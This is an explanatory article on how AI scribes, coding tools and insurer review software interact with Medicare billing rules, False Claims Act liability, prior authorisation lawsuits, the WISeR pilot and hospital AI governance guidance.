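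### Supervision, and why software has no billable minutes

Incident-to billing lets a practice bill for staff services under a physician's name at the physician's full rate. A nurse practitioner who bills independently usually gets 85% of that rate. For a practice to use incident-to billing, the physician must start the course of treatment, stay actively involved in it and supervise the staff.

Most incident-to services need direct supervision, which means the physician is in the office suite and immediately available, though not necessarily in the room. Since 2026, CMS has permanently allowed physicians to supervise most of these services by live video, but not by audio alone. Some services, including remote monitoring, need only general supervision, which means the physician directs the care and is responsible for it but doesn't have to be present.

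AI can produce a record of supervision that never took place. For example, a program might draft monthly statements that the doctor reviewed each patient's readings, and the doctor might sign 300 of them with one click, without looking at any readings. By billing for this care, the provider would be claiming that the doctor had done the reviews.

Software can't be one of the supervised staff either. Medicare's incident-to regulation defines these staff, or "auxiliary personnel", as individuals acting under a practitioner's supervision. Unlike software, individuals can hold a state licence, and the government can exclude them from federal health programmes. CMS also calculates payment for staff time partly from wages, so if a practice counted software's minutes, Medicare would pay it a nurse's wage for work that cost it almost nothing.

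Suppose a nurse spends 8 minutes in a month discussing blood pressure readings with a patient, and a chatbot spends another 12. The main billing code for this work, 99457, requires 20 minutes of a person's time. The nurse's 8 minutes are too few even for the 10-minute code introduced in 2026. If the practice adds the chatbot's time and bills for 20 minutes, the claim is false.

Under this rule, a practice would lose the payment if software that summarises a month of readings cut a nurse's work on a patient from 20 minutes to 8. The practice could be tempted to keep recording 20 minutes.

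### The new rules on remote monitoring

CMS's final rules for 2027 are meant to ensure that a practitioner who bills for remote monitoring knows the patient. According to the National Law Review, the agency was concerned about outside staff who had little relationship with the patient and little contact with the billing practitioner. Commenters also raised the problem of companies cold-calling patients to enrol them.

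From January 2027, the billing practitioner must start remote monitoring at a visit, in person or by telehealth, and discuss it with the patient there. The visit can also cover other matters, and CMS set no deadline for activating the device afterwards. Patients who are already enrolled don't need this visit. Remote therapeutic monitoring, which tracks, for example, how a patient is responding to treatment, will be limited to the practice's established patients, as remote monitoring of physiological readings already is.

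From January 2029, Medicare will pay only if the staff who do the monitoring are direct employees of the practitioner or the practice. They will work under general supervision and may work remotely. Until then, practices can use contractors, but the billing practitioner must retain "meaningful involvement". CMS said practices should not bill for services that lack practitioner oversight or aren't integrated into the patient's care.

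CMS hasn't defined "direct employee", and the employment requirement appears only in the explanatory preamble to the rule. The incident-to regulation, which CMS left unchanged, still allows leased employees and independent contractors. Practices whose nurses work for a hospital affiliate or a staffing company must wait for guidance, which CMS promised to publish before 2029.

The rules allow practices to buy monitoring devices, software and technical support from outside companies, but vendors that also supply nurses will have to change their business. Some practices may respond by automating more of the work, though they will then have fewer minutes to bill.

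Meaningful involvement has no definition either. A note showing that the doctor changed a drug dose after a week of high readings would be good evidence of it, much stronger than a signature under the software's summary.

### What a signature on an AI-drafted note means

Medicare's contractors look for the treating practitioner's signature when they audit a note. Under CMS's manual for these contractors, the signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care provided, even when a scribe wrote it. CMS's guidance for providers treats AI scribes the same way. The practitioner must sign the entry to authenticate it but doesn't have to record who or what transcribed it.

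The signature therefore makes the doctor responsible for every sentence in the note, including those the doctor didn't write. It doesn't certify that the scribe is accurate in general. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* adds that some payers have their own authentication requirements, so a signature that satisfies one payer may not satisfy another.

Some errors in a note affect payment more than others. Since 2021, the level of an office visit has depended on the doctor's total time or the complexity of the decisions, and no longer on how much of the body the doctor examined. An invented decision could therefore raise the level of the visit, while an invented lung examination wouldn't, though it could mislead the next doctor. Suppose a man comes in about a sore knee and mentions that he takes tablets for blood pressure and diabetes. If the AI scribe writes that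 the doctor assessed both conditions and decided to continue the tablets, the note supports level 4 out of 5. If the doctor only nodded, the visit was probably level 3.

The claim is true only if the doctor catches that sentence, which is easy to miss because it is plausible and both conditions are real. Doctors may also have little reason to look for it. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, clinicians said that billing features and productivity incentives influence how AI notes are organised and reviewed. The PYA consultants' webinar *Managing AI Tools* (2026) recommends that the record reflect the clinician's own professional judgement.

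An audio recording would show whether the doctor discussed the tablets. Trilliant Health, a health data company, argues in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* that scribes make claims easier to audit because they leave a digital record of every visit. But the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, warns in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. It also found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy. Deleting recordings can protect patients' privacy, but it leaves a practice with only the signed note to show what happened.

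### What scribes have done to billing

In a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't, using 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. After adoption, doctors billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit than they otherwise would have and saw 0.80 more patients a week. Together, that was 1.81 more RVUs a week, or $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers didn't deny their claims more often.

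TechTarget's *Study* gives the weekly gains as 5.8% more RVUs and 2.8% more visits, which suggests that roughly half the extra billing came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more per visit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the higher billing per visit reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding, which is billing for a more complex service than the one delivered. The unchanged denial rate doesn't show which, because insurers mostly pay claims without reading the notes. Doctors also chose whether to adopt a scribe, so those who did may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

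Less controlled reports give larger estimates. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues) describes a 90-day pilot at McLeod Health, a hospital group in the Carolinas. Among established patients, level 4 visits rose 3.8% and total visits rose 8.5%. The projected gain was $2,629 per provider per month, about ten times the UCSF estimate. The pilot had no comparison group, and the hospital chose doctors who were already among its most efficient at documentation. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month.

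Trilliant Health examined six large health systems that had announced they were using scribes. In each system, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. Scribes were not yet common for much of that period, and the way doctors choose a visit level changed in 2021. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that level 4's share of established-patient visits in physician offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The analysis of the six systems had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the scribes added.

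Higher billing isn't necessarily false billing. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. They cite a study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from an average of 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. Some or all of the extra diagnoses may have been real, in which case the older claims were too low and Medicare had been underpaying.

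Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to measure how scribes affect visit levels, recorded diagnoses and spending, and to separate the effect of seeing more patients from that of more intensive coding. Even with this study, it would be hard to tell whether an individual code was true, because claims don't record what happened during the visit.

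### How insurers have responded

Insurers have been more suspicious, particularly of hospitals. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans' claims for hospital stays, which pay more when the hospital records complications. At the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth had grown fastest, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One plan then audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had grown unusually fast and found that under 20% met the clinical criteria for it.

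The audit is the strongest evidence here, although an insurer conducted it at a single hospital system that it had picked as an outlier. Flat transfusion rates are weaker evidence, since doctors treat milder anaemia with iron. The hospitals with the fastest growth also started well below the 7.9% at the other hospitals, so some of the increase may have been catching up. The analysis didn't identify which hospitals used AI, so it shows only that coding rose at about the same time as hospitals were buying these tools.

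Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's (BCBSA) estimate that rising coding intensity at hospitals cost its member companies about $942 million between 2023 and 2025. BCBSA also estimated that about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide, mostly for outpatient care, "may be tied" to aggressive AI-enabled coding.

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association rejects the accusation. It attributes higher coding to older and sicker patients, simpler cases moving out of hospitals, and changes in coding guidelines. Both sides have money at stake, but according to Axios, insurers and providers in a working group run by the Peterson institute agreed that coding intensity had increased, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread.

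In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. The AHA objects that insurers often cut payments in this way without reading the records, and that providers must then appeal to get paid for care they have already given. The automatic cut also applies to accurate and inflated claims alike, so a doctor who correctly bills a level 4 visit loses money, while one who inflates a level 3 visit to level 4 may end up with the correct payment.

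### The False Claims Act

Medicare, unlike a private insurer, can rely on the False Claims Act. To win a case, the government must show that a claim was false, that the falsehood was material to the decision to pay, and that the provider acted "knowingly". An honest mistake isn't enough, but the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud.

The Act counts three states of mind as knowledge. A provider has actual knowledge if it knows that a claim is false. It is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and avoids finding out. It acts with reckless disregard if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway. These descriptions come from the Supreme Court's decision in *SuperValu* (2023), which held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed at the time. A provider therefore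 can't defend itself with a reasonable interpretation of the rules that its lawyers came up with afterwards.

A provider that loses a False Claims Act case must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, they filed a record 1,297 of these cases in fiscal year 2025, and the Justice Department recovered more than $6.8 billion under the Act that year, including about $5.7 billion from health care.

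A provider must report and return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, even if the billing error was honest. Since 2025, CMS has treated an overpayment as identified once the provider knows about it, or would know but for deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. A provider that promptly starts a good-faith investigation can suspend the deadline for up to 180 days. If it knowingly keeps the money beyond the deadline, the False Claims Act applies to the money it kept.

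### A coding tool approved in bulk

Suppose a clinic buys a program that reads each signed note and proposes a visit level. The program counts every condition in a note as one the doctor dealt with, so it wrongly raises 100 Medicare visits a month from level 3 to level 4. Medicare overpays $30 for each visit. (Trilliant Health puts the usual gap between adjacent codes at $10 to $40.) Every Friday a doctor opens the week's list, clicks "approve all" and closes it within two minutes.

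The program starts in January. At the end of March, the clinic's billing manager emails its owners that the share of level 4 visits has jumped since the program started and that several of the notes she checked don't support that level. Nobody acts until the end of September.

| | January to March | April to September |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 300 | 600 |
| Overpayment | $9,000 | $18,000 |
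| What the clinic knew | The doctor wasn't checking the codes | A manager had found unsupported codes |
| Three times the loss | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| Penalties at $14,000 a claim | $4.2 million | $8.4 million |

All 900 claims were false, and the falsehood was material because the visit level determines the price. Knowledge is harder to establish, because for the first three months the clinic could argue that the doctor believed the program was accurate. Vendors encourage that belief. McGuireWoods notes that some advertise "clean" claim rates above 98%, but a clean claim is just one that the payer accepted without asking for corrections, so the 300 claims in this example would all have counted as clean.

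The government would reply that the doctor knew the approvals involved no checking. Whether that amounts to reckless disregard would depend on what else the doctor knew, such as whether the clinic's training had warned that the program makes mistakes. Accuracy also varies a good deal between products. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system built at Oracle Health was over 36% more accurate than a commercial coding product on a set of real visits. The researchers were testing their own system, but the size of the gap suggests that buyers shouldn't assume a commercial product codes well.

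The email makes the second period much worse for the clinic, which kept submitting claims after one of its managers had found the error. Once told about the problem, the clinic also had a duty to investigate and return the $9,000 from the first period. By ignoring the email, it risked liability for keeping that money.

If the clinic had acted on the email in April, it could have corrected the program, reviewed the affected notes and repaid about $9,000. The table shows the most it could owe in penalties at the lower rate. Most cases settle for much less, and a court can reduce a penalty that is grossly disproportionate to the offence. But because the penalty applies to each claim, software that makes many small errors is expensive, and the clinic faces millions of dollars in penalties over a total loss of $27,000.

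The error in this example would be harder to detect if the clinic also used an AI scribe that wrote the unsupported decisions into the notes. When the billing manager compared the codes with the notes, they would match. She would need a recording, or a doctor who remembered the visits, to find the error.

### Enforcement so far

Few published cases involve AI that drafts notes or chooses codes. Most concern older software, or payments for extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare patients and are paid more for sicker ones. The cases also differ in how much has been established.

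| Case | What the authorities said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion, 2020 | Drug companies paid for alerts designed to increase prescriptions | $145 million; the company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker |
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | The company overstated the accuracy of its AI summaries of hospital records | Settled with Texas without a fine; the company denied wrongdoing |
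| Medical supply scheme, 2025 | Defendants used AI to fake recordings of patients consenting to products | Criminal charges |
| Kaiser Permanente, January 2026 | Doctors came under pressure to add unsupported diagnoses | $556 million; no finding of liability |
| Aetna, March 2026 | The insurer's diagnosis coding overstated how sick patients were | $117.7 million; settled allegations |
| UnitedHealthcare, May 2026 | The insurer defrauded Massachusetts' Medicaid programme of $100 million | State lawsuit |

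Practice Fusion, which sold software for keeping patients' records, admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that an opioid company had paid it nearly $1 million to influence prescribing. The software showed doctors alerts about managing pain, which the opioid company had helped design to increase sales. Doctors made every prescribing decision, so there was a human in the loop, but they didn't know that a drug company had shaped the advice. The Justice Department also made allegations about alerts that other drug companies paid for, and the civil part of the settlement resolved those allegations without a finding.

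The Kaiser case is closer to how today's coding tools work. The Justice Department alleged that Kaiser searched patients' past records for diagnoses that would raise its payments, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of earlier visits, sometimes more than a year later. According to the government, some patients didn't have the conditions, or the doctor hadn't considered them at the visit. Kaiser settled without admitting liability. If the allegations were right, doctors signed off on the additions, but this didn't prevent the overpayments or the case against Kaiser.

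The AHA lists the Aetna settlement and the Massachusetts lawsuit as examples of upcoding by insurers but doesn't describe either as an AI case. McGuireWoods' analysis cites no decided case in which a court held a provider liable for an AI tool's codes, so its account of how prosecutors might argue such a case is an informed forecast. In 2025, a joint Justice Department and HHS working group announced that it would prioritise Medicare Advantage and the manipulation of electronic records to drive unnecessary care.

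### Software fees and kickbacks

The Practice Fusion case rested on the Anti-Kickback Statute. That law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully offer, pay, solicit or accept anything of value in return for referring patients or ordering services that a federal health programme covers. A claim that results from a kickback is also false under the False Claims Act, even if the patient needed the service.

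A hospital that buys software at a fair price and gets no reward for using it has little to worry about. Paying a fee for each use isn't illegal in itself. The questions arise when money or other benefits flow in a direction that rewards more use:

- A vendor gives a clinic a free camera or a rebate that grows with each scan it analyses, and the clinic bills Medicare for the analyses.
- A vendor charges a fee for each use and also finds patients for the clinic, so that the fee partly pays for referrals.
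- A drug or device maker pays for software that the clinic gets free, and the software recommends that company's products.

Federal rules list "safe harbours", which are arrangements that don't count as kickbacks if they meet every condition. The safe harbour for service contracts requires a fee that is set in advance, at fair market value, and doesn't take into account the volume or value of referrals. A per-use fee rises with volume, so if the vendor can also refer patients or recommend the service, the arrangement may not qualify. It isn't automatically illegal, because prosecutors must still prove intent, but the provider can't be certain that it's legal.

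AI makes it harder to apply this law's requirement that a kickback be connected to a claim. Federal appeals courts disagree on how close that connection must be. The Third Circuit requires only a link, while the First, Sixth and Eighth Circuits require proof that the provider wouldn't have submitted the claim without the kickback. If a sponsored assistant recommends a drug to 10,000 doctors, many would have prescribed it anyway. The software's logs could help identify those doctors by showing what each had entered before the recommendation appeared and what changed afterwards.

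### Whether a sign-off protects the provider

Compliance advisers often recommend a human sign-off as the main safeguard, and there are good reasons to have one. Medicare requires a signature on the note. A reviewer who reads the codes and honestly thinks they are right lacks the knowledge that the False Claims Act requires for liability, even if some of the codes turn out to be wrong. The experiments on automation bias also help an honest reviewer, because they show that careful doctors often miss software's mistakes, which is different from disregarding them.

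A sign-off can't make a false claim true. Even a provider that reviewed its claims carefully must return an overpayment when it discovers the error. The vendor is also unlikely to share the cost. McGuireWoods reports that many vendors' contracts make the provider solely responsible for compliance, and some require the provider to compensate the vendor for claims arising from billing errors. The government could cite such a clause as proof that the provider knew it was responsible for checking the output.

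Approving billing codes without reviewing them can be worse for a provider than having no review step. Billing software records when a user approved a code, whether they changed it, which warnings they saw and whether they turned any off. A log showing that a doctor approved 100 visits in 90 seconds, every week for a year, is good evidence that no review took place, and it undermines the provider's explanation that it trusted its reviewer. A clinic with no review step would have no such log, but it would have to explain why nobody checked the program's codes.

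The same records can help a provider that reviews them. McGuireWoods recommends regularly examining overrides and exceptions, rather than only storing them, and comparing coding before and after installing a tool. Dai and colleagues recommend turning off any feature that accepts codes automatically and checking random samples of signed notes against the audio. In the clinic above, comparing January's visit levels with December's would probably have revealed the problem two months before the billing manager did.

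A low rate of changes is hard to interpret on its own. If a doctor alters none of 500 proposed codes, the program may be very accurate or the doctor may not be reading them. An independent coder can tell which by recoding 50 of the visits from the recordings, without seeing the program's codes.

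## Human review when insurers use AI to approve or deny payment

A provider can bill truthfully and still go unpaid, because the insurer also decides whether the patient needed the care. Under prior authorisation, the provider must get the insurer's approval before treatment. In claim review, the insurer checks the bill after treatment and may refuse to pay. Insurers now use software for both, so a clinic's payment can depend on a second human in the loop, who works for the insurer and usually doesn't meet the patient.

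Private Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organisation. In 2023, the plans denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. Only about 12% of those denials were appealed, and the plans reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials, which is roughly 300,000 reversals, or one denial in ten. These figures don't show how many of the unchallenged denials were also wrong.

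### What the reviewer must read, know and sign

A Medicare Advantage plan must base every decision about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The regulation in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* also requires the plan to involve its medical director "where appropriate". If the plan expects to deny any part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate professional must review the decision first. According to FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, this reviewer must hold a current, unrestricted licence and know Medicare's coverage criteria.

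These provisions don't mention algorithms, but CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to the plans, explains how they apply. Software may assist with a decision, but the plan breaks the rule if the software decides from a large data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. If a program predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 16 days in a nursing facility, the plan can't stop paying on day 16 because of that prediction. It can stop only if someone has reassessed her and she no longer meets the criteria for that level of care. A plan also can't refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm's output alone.

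The memo also limits which coverage criteria the software can apply. Plans may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish them on a free public website. Software therefore can't apply an unpublished criterion or change the criteria as it learns from new data.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar duties for state-regulated health plans and insurers. Software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history. The statute that SB 1120 amended also requires the insurer to give the provider the name and phone number of the professional responsible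 for a denial. The federal provision on Medicare Advantage denials requires a review but not a signature.

*The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) reports that Washington, Texas and Arizona also bar insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary based on AI alone. More states passed limits in 2026. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage and of employers' self-funded health plans, which cover many American workers. Laws about medical necessity may also not cover other ways insurers reduce payment. For example, when Cigna automatically pays for an office visit at one level lower, it disputes the billing code rather than the need for the visit.

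### Why a denial needs a human and an approval usually doesn't

Most of these rules let software approve a request by itself. There are good reasons to treat denials more strictly. A denial overrules the clinician who ordered the care, while an approval agrees with that clinician. Insurers also have their own reasons to avoid wrong approvals, which mainly cost them money, whereas a wrong denial saves them money and can leave a patient in pain.

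Reviewing only denials also takes fewer reviewers than reviewing every request. If each review took ten minutes, the 3.2 million Medicare Advantage denials of 2023 would require about 270 full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 50 million requests would require more than 4,000 and would delay patients whose requests clearly qualified for approval.

Requiring human review only for denials has drawbacks. Unnecessary procedures can harm patients, and a reviewer who sees only likely denials won't catch the ones the software approves. If a clinic's AI assistant writes a justification that the doctor barely reads, and the insurer's software approves it, nobody has properly checked the request. The reviewer also knows that the software has already declined to approve each case in the queue, which invites automation bias because agreeing is easiest.

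### The UnitedHealth and Cigna lawsuits

Two lawsuits concern insurers that say their own doctors make the payment decisions. Neither case has reached a verdict, so the plaintiffs' accounts below are allegations unless a court or investigator has established them.

#### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. The newsletter also reports that internal documents included a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of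 the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, staff had a strong reason to treat the estimate as a limit.

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, says that medical directors make its coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan. It called the allegations unfounded, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

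The best-known claim in the case, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", is misleading. The figure comes from the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is little evidence about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and they may send records that the first reviewer lacked. Still, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found plans reversed 97% of appealed denials of skilled nursing care that naviHealth had processed. That rate is hard to reconcile with careful individual review the first time.

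In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law pre-empted most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two contract claims continue because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. An insurer that tells its members who will make coverage decisions may therefore have to prove that those people made them.

In 2026 the court also ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It refused the plaintiffs' requests for financial data on the naviHealth purchase and details of employee incentives, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). By October the case was moving towards a decision on whether it can proceed as a class action. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

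#### Cigna and PxDx

The Cigna case concerns bills for care that patients had already received. Cigna's PxDx system flags claims in which the procedure doesn't match a diagnosis it accepts for that procedure, and a company doctor then signs the denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents and former executives that doctors did this without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. The complaint alleges that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

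Cigna has described PxDx as a simple tool for paying common, inexpensive claims faster, and said that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review comes after treatment. A denial at that point doesn't withhold treatment, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

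If the allegations are true, Cigna had a licensed doctor in the loop for every denial. That would have satisfied a rule requiring only a doctor's approval, but not a rule like SB 1120's, which requires the doctor to consider the patient's history.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has long required prior authorisation for only a few services. It made fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, about one for every hundred patients. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year test called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. Technology companies do the reviews, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

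According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. After a denial, the doctor can send more evidence as often as necessary and ask to speak to a reviewer. A doctor can also skip the prior authorization request, but the company that handles requests will then review the claim before Medicare pays it. If a hospital goes ahead with a denied procedure, Medicare also refuses claims for the associated services, which can include the surgeon's fee.

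#### How the companies earn money

CMS pays each company a percentage of the savings from its reviews. In a hypothetical case where that share is 10% and a denied injection would have cost Medicare $1,000, the company would earn $100 by denying the request and nothing by approving it. CMS says it lowers payments to companies with poor quality scores, but the digital rights group EFF (2026) reports that the records show a reduction of only 5–10%. In the example above, a company with a poor score would still get at least $90.

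Stronger safeguards also apply. The company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, and CMS audits its decisions and can remove it for making too many mistakes. The company also loses its payment if the provider or patient wins an appeal over the claim. But that appeal is possible only if the patient has been treated and a claim has been filed. If a patient gives up after a denial, there is no claim to appeal, so the company seems to keep its payment. The clinician who reviews the denial also works for the company that profits from it.

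#### The first months

EFF sued CMS for its records in March and has published about 1,800 pages. The letters and status reports describe a hurried start. The table covers five of the six companies. Its figures come from EFF, Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026), and, for Texas, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

| State | Company | What happened in early 2026 |
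|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | By late February, CMS had learned that no decision letters had gone out |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its online portal missed an extended deadline of 5 February |
| Texas | Cohere Health | It approved about 62% of requests at the first attempt |
| Washington | Virtix Health | It denied more requests than it approved in the first three months |

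The companies were supposed to answer within three days. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems that it said didn't affect clinical review. Cohere says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, which would fit CMS's rule, but the remaining requests go to a person after the software has failed to approve them.

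Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and said it would approve every request until it was. It could approve requests without a clinician because only denials need one.

The best evidence on the programme's effect comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country. From January to June, back injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). There was no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but left out, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall. The gap for back injections narrowed from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, so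 some of the early fall may have been delays that eased as the backlog cleared.

Neprash said the study can't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients who didn't get the care, or have independent doctors judge a sample of denied requests.

### Insurers' reasons and providers' reply

Supporters of AI review argue that it is faster and more consistent than human review and reduces waste. Ahzam Afzal, who runs a health care company, said that applying the criteria more consistently should give patients quicker answers (Law, 2025, *Medicare's AI pilot must keep 'human in the loop' to ensure transparency*). CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of American health spending. According to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, traditional Medicare made $34.0 billion in improper payments in 2026, or 7.3% of its total,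 although that figure includes payments with missing paperwork for care that patients may have needed.

Some House Democrats oppose prior authorisation in traditional Medicare but back a bill to speed it up in Medicare Advantage. These positions are compatible, because faster software shortens a review that already exists, while WISeR added a review to procedures that doctors could previously schedule at once. A column from HFMA, an association for health care finance managers, nevertheless accuses the Democrats of inconsistency.

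Providers reply that the programme has moved costs onto them. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved, and hospitals had added staff to handle the paperwork. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), Chris McMullen, a spine and sports doctor at the University of Washington, described "blanket denials" and patients waiting in pain. These accounts come from people who lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, but the agency's own letters confirm many of the delays. The letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

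Critics also doubt that the clinician's review protects patients. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, EFF argues that review works only if reviewers have enough time to evaluate each request and the authority to override the software. Afzal supports AI review but wants a named reviewer to sign every denial, with a plain explanation of the reasons. A name would give the treating doctor someone to question, but it wouldn't show how long that person spent on the file. CMS could check this in its audits by comparing the software's recommendation with the clinician's decision and measuring the time between them.

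Congress may end the programme before anyone settles these questions. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had already approved a spending bill that would have defunded WISeR, but the bill stalled. The current stopgap funding law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to end the programme. CMS plans to expand WISeR and to exempt doctors whose requests it consistently approves. A 2025 planning document lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, some of which would need much faster decisions than the companies have managed so far.

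## How providers write down who does what, and who is liable for harm

When a rule requires clinicians to review software's output, the hospital or clinic still has to decide which clinician does the review, what they look at and how long they get. A role definition is a written record of those decisions. Staff work from it, auditors compare it with what staff did, and lawyers will ask for it if a patient is hurt.

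### What the national guidance covers

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, technology companies and patient groups, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, checks for bias, and training. It recommends that hospitals put someone with technical expertise in charge of their use of AI, decide who monitors each tool, and check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork.

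The guidance doesn't specify who reviews an individual output, what that person must read, how long the review should take or when the reviewer may overrule the software. A commentary, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), argues that words such as "appropriate" and "relevant" leave the hard questions unresolved. It also predicts that hospitals will need substantial new spending, including on executives who understand AI.

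The two organisations called their document "initial" and "high-level" and promised more detail. In May, CHAI (2026) released playbooks on eight subjects, from AI policy to managing vendors. In its slides for community clinics, *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), CHAI tells clinics to define override and escalation paths, set up incident reporting and decide in advance what would make them retire a tool. It also claims that 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI, while fewer than 30% have a formal framework for governing it.

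The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification a week after the playbooks. It assesses how a hospital governs AI but does not validate individual products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a certified hospital may still be using a poor tool.

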